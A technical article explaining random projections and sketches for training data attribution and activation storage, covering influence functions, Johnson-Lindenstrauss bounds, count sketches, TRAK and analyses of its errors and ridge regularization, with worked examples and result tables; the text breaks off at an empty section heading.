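# Random projections and sketching for training data attribution and activation analysis

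## Training gradients, influence scores and random sketches

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a machine-learning model. For instance, if a language model repeats a false claim, an analyst may want to know which documents the claim came from. The methods that scale to large models compute one vector for each training example and one for the behavior, then rank the examples by a product of each example's vector with the behavior's vector. Each vector has as many entries as the model has parameters, so a large model and a large training set together produce too many numbers to store.

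Activation analysis has a milder form of the same problem. An activation is the vector of internal values that a model computes at one layer for one token of text. At two bytes per value, a layer 4,096 values wide takes only 8 KB per token, but storing that one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes about 8 TB.

Random projection makes both jobs practical. Before looking at any data, the analyst draws a random linear map from d dimensions to a much smaller number k, the projection dimension. The map turns each long vector into a short one, called a sketch, and the analyst then compares only the sketches. Each comparison has some random error. The size of this error, and whether it can change the resulting ranking, depend on k, the kind of random map and the vectors themselves.

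### The influence score

Suppose a model with d parameters has reached the minimum of its average loss over n training examples. The per-example gradient g_i is the vector of d numbers describing how example i's loss would change with each parameter. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to neural networks a formula from robust statistics that uses these gradients to estimate how the model's output would differ if example i had never been in the training set. Retraining without the example would measure this difference directly, but retraining n times is impractical.

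The derivation is short. Give example i a small extra weight ε in the training loss. At the new minimum the total gradient is still zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

H · (dθ/dε) + g_i = 0,

where θ stands for the parameters and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The parameters therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹g_i. Removing the example amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which shifts the parameters by roughly H⁻¹g_i/n. Now take a query, such as the loss on one test document, with gradient g_q. Its loss changes by about g_qᵀH⁻¹g_i/n. The factor 1/n is the same for every example and drops out of any ranking, which leaves the influence score:

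I(i) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

A positive score means that the query's loss would go up without example i, so the example helped. (Koh and Liang print a minus sign in front, because their formula describes adding weight to an example instead of taking it away.)

H is a curvature matrix that describes how sharply the training loss bends in each parameter direction. Where the loss bends sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, so removing one example changes little, but the same gradient moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang show why this weighting matters with a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 therefore appears to help with a test image of a 7, when many of them actually hurt.

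With this weighting, the formula was accurate on small models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on ten classes of handwritten digits, picked a test image that the model misclassified, and took the 500 training images with the largest scores. They removed each image in turn, retrained the model, and found that the actual change in test loss closely matched the predicted change. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that the parameters are at its exact minimum. Both assumptions hold for this logistic regression, but neither holds for a large neural network.

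One consequence is that the Hessian of a neural network can be singular, in which case H⁻¹ does not exist. Practitioners deal with this in two moves. They replace the Hessian with a relative that has no negative eigenvalues, usually the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix or the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix is an average of products ggᵀ of gradients with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and for the standard language-model loss it coincides with the Gauss-Newton matrix. A cheaper variant, the empirical Fisher, uses the real training labels, so it needs nothing beyond the per-example gradients. The other move is ridge regularization, also called damping: add a small constant λ to the diagonal before inverting. The score that people compute in practice is then

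I(i) = g_qᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g_i,

with H now standing for whichever curvature matrix the method uses.

The ridge term λ caps the weight of flat directions, because a direction with curvature λ_j has weight 1/(λ_j + λ). Suppose three directions have curvatures 100, 1 and 0.0001. Without a ridge, their weights are 0.01, 1 and 10,000, so the flattest direction dominates. With λ = 0.1, the weights become about 0.01, 0.9 and 10. The choice of λ therefore affects which differences between examples count, as well as numerical stability.

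### What storage costs

A single query does not require storing any gradients. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹g_q once, using an iterative method that never forms H, and then take its dot product with each training gradient as that gradient is computed. But each new query requires recomputing the gradients for the whole training set, so anyone running many queries on one model would rather compute the gradients once and store them.

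Storing a gradient for every training example is impractical for large models without compression. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, give the size of one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model as 16 GB in half precision (two bytes per number). A million training examples then need 16 petabytes. Projecting each gradient to k = 4,096 dimensions compresses it by a factor of nearly two million, to 8 KB, so the whole set takes about 8 GB and fits in a laptop's memory.

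The curvature matrix shrinks too, and by more. At full size it would have 8 billion rows and as many columns, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. If P is the k × d matrix of the random map, the projected version PHPᵀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, some 17 million entries, which any workstation can invert. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GRASS*, describe the resulting two-stage routine. In the cache stage, the program computes and projects all the training gradients, builds the small curvature matrix and multiplies its inverse into each stored vector. In the attribute stage it projects the query gradient and takes n short inner products. (Some methods avoid the large matrix in a different way, through layer-by-layer approximations such as K-FAC, which builds a layer's curvature from two small matrices.)

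### Distances and inner products after projection

The usual justification for all this is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, prove it in the following form. Take any n points in d dimensions and a distortion ε between 0 and 1. If

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3),

then there is a map f into k dimensions such that, for every pair of points u and v,

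(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖².

For a million points and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 4 × 13.816 = 55.26 and the denominator is 0.005 − 0.00033 = 0.00467, so k must be about 11,800. The function *sklearn.random_projection.johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* in scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, returns 11,841. The bound does not depend on the original dimension d, so a million vectors of length 20,000 need the same k as a million vectors of length 8 billion. Reducing the distortion raises k much more than adding points does. At ε = 0.1, going from ten thousand points to a million raises k by only half, from 7,894 to 11,841, but a million points at 1% distortion need 1,112,658 dimensions.

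The theorem bounds the distortion of squared distances, so ε = 0.1 means roughly 5% on the distances themselves. It guarantees only that a good map exists. The proof projects the points onto a random subspace, bounds the chance of a bad distortion for one pair by 2/n², and adds this up over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This leaves a success probability of at least 1/n per draw, which is one in a million here. A somewhat larger k makes a single draw almost certain to work. Using the same tail bounds but requiring a failure chance of at most 2/n³ per pair raises the constant from 4 to 6 and k to about 17,800. The draw then fails with probability at most one in a million.

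For a million points and k = 4,096, Dasgupta and Gupta's inequality gives a distortion of about 17%. Researchers have proved that, in the worst case, k must grow in proportion to ln n/ε² whatever map is used.

Attribution relies on inner products more than on distances. The lemma extends to inner products because ⟨x, y⟩ equals (‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖²)/4. *Dimensionality Reduction of Affine Variational Inequalities Using Random Projections* (2014) gives the standard guarantee that the error stays below ε‖x‖‖y‖ except with probability 4·exp(−(ε²/2 − ε³/3)k/2). This bound depends on the lengths of the two vectors and not on their inner product, so when two long gradients are almost perpendicular, the allowed error can be larger than the inner product itself.

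The variance makes this concrete. For a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that lengths are right on average, the projected inner product is correct on average and has variance

(‖x‖²‖y‖² + ⟨x, y⟩²)/k.

This is a special case of a formula in *OPORP* (Li and Li, 2023). *Asymmetric Random Projections* (Ryder, Karnin and Liberty, 2019) proves the same expression as an upper bound for a wider family of random matrices, including random sign matrices.

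If both vectors are scaled to length 1, their inner product is their cosine. For perpendicular vectors, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1/√k, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, at k = 4,096. A training example whose gradient has a cosine of 0.01 with the query therefore can't be reliably distinguished from an unrelated one. The problem gets worse as the search gets larger. Among a million unrelated examples with roughly Gaussian errors, the highest estimate would be about 0.076, nearly five standard deviations above zero. An example with a true cosine of 0.05 would probably rank below some of these unrelated examples, while an example at 0.3 would still rank above them. Whether k = 4,096 is enough thus depends on how much larger the real influences are than the rest, and the lemma has no bearing on that.

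Li and Li rescale each sketch to length 1 before comparing, which improves estimates for very similar vectors with little extra computation. Without rescaling, the variance above is largest when the two vectors are identical, even though their sketches are also identical. Rescaling reduces the variance of the estimated cosine ρ from about (1 + ρ²)/k to about (1 − ρ²)²/k. This is a 200-fold reduction at ρ = 0.95 but almost no reduction at ρ = 0.05, so rescaling helps far more with near-duplicates than with weakly related examples.

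The discussion so far concerns plain inner products, but an influence score also has an inverse matrix between the two gradients. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances does not by itself control how projection affects this inverse.

### Kinds of sketch and their costs

The simplest sketch fills a k × d matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, multiplies each gradient by it, and divides by √k. Random signs, +1 or −1 with equal chance, work just as well. Dasgupta and Gupta note that the same bound on k holds for them, and by Li and Li's formula the variance is slightly smaller, by 2Σx_i²y_i²/k. Either way, for d = 8 billion and k = 4,096 the matrix has 33 trillion entries. It takes up 66 TB in half precision, or 4 TB if each entry is a sign stored in one bit, and sketching each gradient takes 33 trillion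 multiplications. A program can avoid storing the matrix by regenerating it in pieces from a random seed, but it still has to do the arithmetic. Schioppa's *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* describes how earlier attribution studies worked around this by keeping the gradients of only a few layers. One study of the language model BERT used 15 million of its 110 million parameters.

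A sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform has only t nonzero entries in each column of its matrix. Each coordinate of the gradient then contributes to t sketch entries instead of all k, which reduces the number of multiplications from kd to td. The program can also skip any zeros in the gradient. *The Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform is Even Faster* (Fandina, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2022) reviews how small t can be. The best known construction needs t proportional to (ln n)/ε, and a lower bound rules out a much smaller t if the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of vectors.

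The count sketch ignores that lower bound and sets t = 1. It assigns each coordinate a random sign and one random bucket out of k, then adds up the signed values in each bucket. The cost is d additions, however large k is. Here is one by hand, from six coordinates to three buckets, for two vectors:

x = (3, −1, 0, 2, 1, −2)
y = (2, 0, 1, 1, −1, −2)

Suppose the random draw sends coordinates 1 and 3 to bucket A, 4 and 6 to bucket B, and 2 and 5 to bucket C, and gives coordinates 1 to 6 the signs +, −, −, +, +, −.

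| Bucket | Coordinates with signs | Sketch of x | Sketch of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1st, −3rd | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| B | +4th, −6th | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| C | −2nd, +5th | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The true inner product of x and y is 6 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 11. The sketches give 3·1 + 4·3 + 2·(−1) = 13. The excess of 2 comes entirely from collisions, that is, from products of one coordinate of x with a different coordinate of y in the same bucket. Bucket A contributes −3, bucket B +6 and bucket C −1. Had the sign of the sixth coordinate come out the other way, bucket B would have contributed −6 and the estimate would have been 1. Over all possible signs these terms cancel, so the estimate is right on average, but with three buckets it is very noisy. Li and Li's variance for the count sketch is

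(‖x‖²‖y‖² + ⟨x, y⟩² − 2Σx_i²y_i²)/k,

which here equals (209 + 121 − 114)/3 = 72, a standard deviation of about 8.5 around a true value of 11.

That expression is identical to the variance for a dense matrix of random signs, so the count sketch is as accurate on average for a fraction of the work, but its errors can be rarer and much larger. Take a vector of length 1 with two equal nonzero coordinates, and sketch it with k = 4,096. With a dense random-sign matrix, the squared length is off by about 1/64 nearly every time. With a count sketch, it is exactly right unless the two coordinates share a bucket, which happens once in 4,096 draws on average and makes the squared length either 0 or 2.

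This is why the count sketch cannot satisfy the lemma for all vectors, a limitation that Fandina and colleagues and *A Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform using Fast Hashing* (2023) both state. It works when a vector's largest entry is small relative to its norm. The sketch also uses the same random draw for every gradient in the store. If two parameters dominate the gradients of many examples and collide, all those examples share the resulting error, and averaging over them does not reduce it.

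The count sketch is this accurate because it gives every coordinate exactly one bucket; sparsity alone is not enough. If each entry of the matrix were instead nonzero independently with probability 1/k, the columns would still average one nonzero each, but about 37% of them would be empty and the sketch would lose those coordinates. By Li and Li's formulas, this adds a variance of about Σx_i²y_i² that does not shrink as k grows. Li and Li also make all the buckets the same size, which multiplies the count sketch's variance by (d − k)/(d − 1). That factor is practically 1 for gradients, where k is a millionth of d, but it halves the variance for an activation cut from 4,096 coordinates to 2,048.

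The subsampled randomized Hadamard transform is another way to handle dominant coordinates. It spreads the vector's weight across many coordinates, then samples some of them. In Heo and colleagues' formulation, the transform pads the vector with zeros to a length p that is a power of two, flips the sign of each coordinate at random, multiplies by the p × p Hadamard matrix, keeps k randomly chosen coordinates, and multiplies by √(p/k). The entries of the Hadamard matrix are all ±1/√p, and its recursive structure lets a program apply it in log₂ p rounds of additions and subtractions without forming the matrix. If a vector has a single nonzero coordinate, all its entries have the same magnitude after the transform, so any k of them represent it equally well. The random signs guard against the opposite case, in which a vector whose entries already have equal magnitude ends up with a single nonzero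 entry.

The transform takes about p log₂ p operations, even when the gradient is mostly zeros, because it first turns the zeros into nonzero values. *A Sparse Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform* (2010) cites this weakness as a reason to use hashing instead. The older Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform follows the same plan but uses a sparse Gaussian matrix in place of the final sampling. This keeps k at its optimal order but requires more computation, though Fandina and colleagues showed that the increase is smaller than earlier analyses had suggested.

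| Sketch | Operations per gradient | With d = 8 billion, k = 4,096 | Cheaper if the gradient has zeros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian or random signs | kd | 33 trillion | yes |
| Sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss, t per column | td | 8 billion × t | yes |
| Count sketch | d | 8 billion | yes |
| Subsampled randomized Hadamard | p log₂ p | about 280 billion | no |

Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. Graphics processors are much better at dense multiplication than at scattered memory access, and Schioppa found that the lookups in the Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform made it unacceptably slow on Google's TPU chips.

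### Measuring what compression costs

An evaluation of a compressed influence score should test whether the sketch reproduces the score that the uncompressed gradients would have given, and whether that uncompressed score predicts what would happen if someone retrained the model on different data. A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other.

Rank agreement measures how well the compressed score reproduces the full score. For each query, the evaluator ranks the same candidate examples by compressed and by uncompressed score, then compares the two rankings. Spearman correlation compares the entire rankings and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. An analyst usually reads only the top of the list, so Heo and colleagues also report NDCG@20. It checks which of the top 20 examples by uncompressed score appear in the first 20 of the compressed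 ranking, and gives position t the weight 1/log₂(t + 1). A wrong example in first place lowers NDCG@20 by 14% of its maximum, and one in twentieth place lowers it by about 3%. The evaluator doesn't need to retrain any models, but does need to compute the uncompressed scores for a sample of examples. For their larger models, Heo and colleagues used 1,000 candidates and 100 queries.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures how well influence scores predict the results of retraining. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and records the loss on the query. The prediction for each subset is the negative of the sum of its examples' influence scores, since helpful examples lower the loss. LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses across the subsets, averaged over queries. Heo and colleagues use 100 subsets, each with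 half of the data, for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. This test is demanding because the influence formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, but here its scores are simply added to predict the effect of removing half the training set. Training is also partly random, so even a perfect predictor would score below 1.

The tail-patch score reverses the experiment and needs far less computing. Researchers train the finished model for one more step on the examples that a method retrieved for a query, then measure how much the query's probability rises. A large rise shows that the retrieved examples can push the model toward the behavior, but not that the model learned the behavior from them. Training on a good paraphrase of the query would raise the query's probability even if the model had never been trained on that paraphrase before.

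Measuring LDS requires retraining a model dozens of times, which takes too much compute for large models, so researchers often use rank agreement instead. Heo and colleagues compared the two measures on GPT-2, where they could compute both. Across 28 configurations, 25 compressed and 3 uncompressed, those whose rankings agreed more with a strong uncompressed reference also tended to have higher LDS. The correlation with LDS was 0.95 for NDCG@20 and 0.84 for agreement over the whole ranking. This is decent support for using rank agreement to choose between methods, at least on a model of that size, but weaker support for trusting any single result. Both correlations are based on averages over many queries, and a method with a high average can still return the wrong twenty examples for a particular query. For their models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues report only rank agreement.

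## TRAK: randomly projecting the whole gradient

The idea of projecting first and computing influence afterwards is older than its use on neural networks. Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *Influence Sketching*, applied it to a malware detector, a logistic regression on 98,450 features of 2.3 million Windows programs. They wanted to know which training files human experts should inspect first. Their score was Cook's distance, a statistic from the 1970s that measures how far the fitted parameters as a whole would move without example i, so it needs no query:

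c_i = r_i² · h_i/(1 − h_i)

Here r_i is the residual, the gap between the example's label and the model's prediction. The leverage h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i is large when the example's features x_i are unusual compared with the whole dataset X. (For logistic regression, the algorithm first reweights the rows and residuals by the predicted probabilities.) The difficulty is inverting a 98,450 × 98,450 matrix. Wojnowicz and colleagues multiplied X by a very sparse random matrix with k = 5,000 columns and computed the leverages from the shortened rows, which took about an hour and a half on one machine. They justify this by noting that leverage depends only on the column space of X, which a random projection roughly preserves if k is at least the dataset's numerical rank.

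Deleting the top-scoring 10% of the training files and retraining lowered test accuracy from 99.47% to 90.24%, while deleting the same number of random files lowered it only to 99.45%. Manual inspection of the ten most influential files that were labeled "clean" but that the model classified as malware found eight to be malicious or at least dubious. These accuracies come from a lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and Wojnowicz and colleagues admit that their argument does not straightforwardly cover penalized regressions.

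They also ran the method with two independent projections, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.9995. The random error was therefore small, but both runs must share a systematic error, because the leverages of a dataset always add up to the number of linearly independent columns. If all the original features are independent, the leverages sum to 98,450 before projection and 5,000 after, so the average leverage falls to about a twentieth (k/d) of its true value. Once there is a query, projection does not shrink all scores equally, so it can change their ranking.

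### How TRAK computes a score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to neural networks with *TRAK*, short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". They replace the network with a logistic regression, for which good influence formulas already existed, and shrink that regression until solving it takes little compute.

The replacement relies on a convenient choice of output. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and let f = log(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. The usual classification loss, −log p, is then exactly log(1 + e^(−f)), the loss of a logistic regression, however many classes there are. What remains nonlinear is how f depends on the parameters. TRAK replaces f with its tangent at the trained parameters θ*:

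f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*)

The result is an ordinary logistic regression in which each example's input vector is its gradient ∇f. This vector has one entry per model parameter, which is far too many, so the second step multiplies it by a random Gaussian matrix P with k rows, giving φ_i = P∇f(z_i; θ*).

For the third step, Park and colleagues start from a formula that estimates how a logistic regression's output would change without one example, by taking a single Newton step from the fitted parameters. They drop two of its factors, which leaves

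score(i) = φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i),

where φ_q is the query's projected gradient, Φ stacks the projected gradients of all n training examples, and p_i is the probability that the model gives to example i's correct label. A positive score means that the example raises the query's log-odds. Examples that the model already classifies with near certainty have 1 − p_i close to zero and so get almost no credit.

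This is nearly the influence score that Koh and Liang derived. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p_i)∇f, so the last two factors are the projected loss gradient up to sign, and ΦᵀΦ serves as the curvature matrix, without a ridge term. The overall scale of P does not matter, since doubling every φ leaves the score unchanged.

Training the same network twice gives somewhat different models, and that difference isn't due to any training example. The fourth step therefore averages over M models, each trained on a random subset of the data and each with its own projection. TRAK averages the factor φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i and the factor 1 − p_i separately, then multiplies the two averages. Finally, soft thresholding moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount and sets scores with magnitude below that amount to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, 0.35 becomes 0.25 and 0.06 becomes 0. This makes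 sense if each prediction depends on only a few training examples. Thresholding helped on the two image tasks with many classes but not on the two binary tasks.

Park and colleagues tested what each factor contributes on a classifier of cat and dog photos, with k = 2,000. The complete estimator had an LDS of 0.499. Removing the inverse matrix, which leaves a plain inner product of gradients scaled by 1 − p_i, reduced the LDS to 0.056. Removing the factor 1 − p_i reduced it to 0.391. TRAK also drops a weight of p_i(1 − p_i) for each example inside the inverse. The theory requires this weight, but restoring it lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.403.

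### The original results

The main alternative to TRAK in 2023 was datamodels, a method that retrains a model on thousands of random subsets of the training data and fits a linear regression to predict the model's output from which examples were in the subset. The table compares the two methods at the budgets that Park and colleagues chose, with times on one A100 GPU.

| Task and model | TRAK: models, minutes | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models, minutes | Datamodels: LDS |
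|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-9 | 5, 3 | 0.203 | 1,000, 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos in ten classes), ResNet-9 | 20, 20 | 0.271 | 5,000, 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI (matching questions to answers), BERT | 10, 640 | 0.416 | 20,000, 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes), ResNet-18 | 100, 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000, 525,000 | 0.145 |

Datamodels can overtake TRAK with still more retraining, but here TRAK did better in less than a hundredth of the time. Influence functions in the style of Koh and Liang scored between 0.037 and 0.114 on the three tasks where Park and colleagues report them. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the influence functions used only the gradients of the last layer. With 100 models, restricting TRAK to features from the last layer lowered its LDS from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI and from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10. Much of TRAK's advantage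 thus came from projecting the whole gradient.

Averaging over models also raised the LDS a great deal. With a single model, the LDS on cats and dogs was only 0.096. This matters for large language models, because an analyst usually has one finished model and cannot train nineteen more. Saved checkpoints can partly substitute for separately trained models. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

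The largest model in these experiments was mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. Park and colleagues used TRAK to look for the texts from which the model had learned particular facts. On a benchmark that counts a text as correct if it states the fact, TRAK did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 against 0.77. They then removed the 500 top-ranked texts for each of 50 facts and fine-tuned the model again. Removing TRAK's choices lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, while removing BM25's lowered it by 10%. Removing every text that the benchmark listed as stating one of the facts lowered it by only 12%. So the texts that state a fact can be quite different from the texts that the model needs in order to learn it, and TRAK was better than BM25 at finding the texts the model needs.

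The experiment on projection dimension gave a less intuitive result. If projection only added error, a larger k would always be better. On cats and dogs, the LDS instead rose with k up to a point and then fell, and the best k was larger when TRAK averaged over more models. Park and colleagues suggest that a small k acts as a kind of regularization, which is plausible for a formula with no ridge term: as k approaches n, ΦᵀΦ comes close to being singular and its inverse amplifies noise. (Later ablations, which Hu and colleagues cite, attribute the pattern to an interaction between k and the ridge strength λ.)

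### Separating the errors

A good LDS does not show which of TRAK's approximations are accurate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three of them separately: the linearization, the leave-one-out formula (the single Newton step, including the factors that Park and colleagues dropped) and the projection. It compares each with the true influence, which is the change in the model's output after retraining without the example.

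They consider two extreme cases. In the related case, the query is the training example itself. In the unrelated case, the query is independent of the training set. Their results depend on ‖β*‖, the length of the parameter vector of the model that supposedly generated the data. This is a large number in their setting, and in their simulations its square equals the number of input features. Leaving out logarithmic and similarly slow-growing factors, the sizes are:

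| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from linearizing | ‖β*‖²/n | ‖β*‖/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula, at most | ‖β*‖²/n^1.5 | ‖β*‖/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | (‖β*‖²/n) · (k/d) | (‖β*‖/n) · √(k/d) |

Linearization introduces an error of the same order as the influence itself, whereas the error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller than the influence by a factor of √n and can be ignored. In a simulation with three classes and d = 200 parameters, the linearized scores of related examples were 1.6 to 1.8 times too large. The largest scores of unrelated examples were also about 1.8 times too large, so the relative separation between the two groups hardly changed.

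Projection does change the gap, for geometric reasons. Let a and b be the query and training gradients, each multiplied by H^(−1/2), where H is the curvature matrix. The unprojected score is aᵀb, and the projected score is aᵀΠb, where Π projects orthogonally onto a k-dimensional subspace of the original d-dimensional space. If the curvature is similar in all directions, the orientation of that subspace is roughly random.

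If a unit vector has d = 200 dimensions, projecting it onto a random subspace of k = 50 dimensions preserves k/d, or a quarter, of its squared length on average. For a related example with a = b, the score therefore falls from 1 to about 0.25.

For an unrelated example, a and b are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√200, or 0.071. Projection halves the length of each vector, which alone would again reduce the score to a quarter. But the projected vectors have only 50 dimensions, so their typical cosine rises to 1/√50, or 0.141. The score becomes 0.25 × 0.141 = 0.035, which is its earlier value multiplied by √(k/d) = 1/2.

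Projection reduces the ratio of the related score to the typical unrelated score from 14 to 7. In general, it multiplies this ratio by √(k/d). Rescaling cannot undo this, because multiplying all the scores by d/k would restore the related ones but make the unrelated ones √(d/k) times too large.

### When related and unrelated scores merge

Tong and colleagues measured this in the three-class simulation, using 100 related pairs and 1,000 unrelated ones. Their strictest test divides the 5% quantile of the related scores (in absolute value) by the 95% quantile of the unrelated scores. Nearly all related pairs outscore nearly all unrelated ones when this ratio is above 1, and the two groups overlap when it is below 1. The last column of the table gives the ratio predicted by the √(k/d) rule, starting from the unprojected value of 1.49.

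| Score | Related 5% / unrelated 95% | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 | |
| Linearized | 1.49 | |
| Leave-one-out formula, no projection | 1.49 | |
| TRAK, k = 150 (0.75d) | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| TRAK, k = 100 (0.5d) | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| TRAK, k = 50 (0.25d) | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| TRAK, k = 20 (0.1d) | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The rule fits reasonably well. The overlap at small k is worse for a search than the ratios may suggest. In a collection of a million unrelated examples, 50,000 score above the 95% quantile, so at k = 50 a weakly scoring related example would rank below at least that many unrelated ones. The strongest related examples are easier to distinguish from unrelated ones. Even at k = 20, the 95% quantile of the related scores was 3.9 times that of the unrelated scores, down from 9.1 times for true influence.

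From the orders of magnitude, Tong and colleagues derive that k must be much larger than d/‖β*‖² to keep the two groups apart. The theory does not fix the constants, so this condition does not give a specific value for k. In the simulation, the groups overlapped even though k = 20 was ten times d/‖β*‖², which was 2.

Real queries are rarely exact copies of a training example. When the two are only partly similar, Tong and colleagues show that the influence shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation between them, as long as it stays above the level for unrelated examples. A paraphrase or a loosely related document therefore starts with a smaller lead over the unrelated examples, and less compression is enough to erase that lead.

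They also tested the approximations on real data, using a linear CIFAR-10 classifier with d = 1,800 parameters. For each of 100 test images, they ranked the same 100 training images by true influence and by each approximation. No test image was in the training set, so the experiment tests how well each approximation orders fairly weak influences, rather than whether it finds an exact copy.

| Score | Correct top image, out of 100 queries | Average overlap of the top ten |
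|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out formula, no projection | 75 | 77% |
| TRAK, k = 1,350 | 68 | 58% |
| TRAK, k = 900 | 44 | 47% |
| TRAK, k = 450 | 26 | 34% |

Even the smallest sketch retains some information, since random guessing would get only one top image right and an overlap of 10%. But compressing only fourfold lost about two thirds of the correct top images, and no method, with or without projection, reproduced the exact order of the top ten for any query.

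Tong and colleagues therefore conclude that TRAK does not preserve the exact ranking of training examples by true influence, and that the size of a score does not reliably estimate the size of the effect. They also conclude that TRAK can still separate strongly influential examples from those with almost no influence if k is large enough. So an analyst can reasonably use it to find a handful of dominant examples, but should not read much into whether a document ranked fourth or fortieth.

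Averaging scores over M independent models with independent projections relaxes the requirement on k, because the noise in the unrelated scores partly cancels while the related scores keep their size. For a straightforward average of scores, M·k, rather than k alone, must be much larger than d/‖β*‖². Ten models with k = 4,000 then separate related from unrelated scores about as well as one model with k = 40,000. TRAK instead averages its two factors separately, which adds a bias that more models do not remove, but Tong and colleagues calculate that this bias distorts the magnitudes of the scores while leaving the two groups separated. Soft thresholding can also help if the threshold lies between the two groups.

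The proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples (d < n) and similar curvature in every direction. For d > n, Tong and colleagues give only a preliminary calculation with a ridge term, which yields the same factors of k/d and √(k/d) if the curvature is still similar in every direction.

Most networks that people want to study, including those in the original TRAK experiments, violate both assumptions. The BERT model for QNLI had 110 million parameters, 50,000 training examples and k = 4,000. This makes √(k/d) 0.006, so under the rule the ratio of related to unrelated scores would shrink by a factor of more than 150 for each model, which is hard to reconcile with an LDS of 0.416. A likely explanation is that k needs to be large only relative to the effective dimension rather than d, as Hu and colleagues prove for scores with a ridge term. The gradients of 50,000 examples span at most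 50,000 directions, and the effective dimension is smaller still if the curvature is concentrated in a few of those.

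## Regularization and the sketch size an influence score needs

The version of TRAK that Park and colleagues published has no ridge term. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, found that adding one can reverse an analyst's conclusions. They trained a music-generating model on 67,219 tracks and used TRAK to rank those tracks for each of 7,148 generated samples.

For each query, Han and colleagues then took the 300 highest-ranked tracks and measured how closely they resemble one another in rhythm, harmony and timbre (tone color). They made the same measurement on 200 random groups of 300 tracks. Their score is how many standard deviations the top-ranked group is from the random average, averaged over all queries. A harmony score of +1 means that the top-ranked tracks are more alike in harmony than a random selection, and −5 means that they are far more varied. The comparison leaves out the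 query, so the score describes the retrieved group and does not test whether those tracks influenced the output.

The model generates audio in three stages. These are the scores for the last one, which fills in the finest acoustic detail:

| k | λ | Rhythm | Harmony | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0 | −2.11 | −5.52 | −6.78 |
| 2,048 | 0.01 | −0.05 | +1.31 | −0.53 |
| 4,096 | 0 | −0.99 | −5.70 | −6.15 |
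| 4,096 | 0.01 | +0.45 | +1.25 | +0.73 |

Larger ridges changed the harmony score very little. At k = 4,096, the score stayed between +1.25 and +1.30 for every λ tested from 0.01 to 100.

Doubling k barely changed the harmony score at λ = 0, while adding a small ridge reversed it at either k, so too small a sketch cannot be the whole explanation. Sketch size may still contribute, because the last stage has 1,005,520 two-second training segments, and their gradients may span nearly that many directions. Both values of k are less than half a percent of that number.

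The positive scores also warrant caution. At λ = 0.01 and k = 4,096, TRAK's scores for the training segments under different queries had an average absolute correlation of 0.64, so many queries probably share much of their top 300. In the two earlier stages, the scores at k = 4,096 and λ = 0 match those at λ = 100 to within 0.01, while λ = 0.01 gives clearly different values. This is odd because a very large ridge reduces TRAK to a plain inner product of sketches, which has no obvious reason to agree with a full inverse. The software's handling of λ = 0 may therefore have contributed to the reversal.

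### Why preserving distances is not enough

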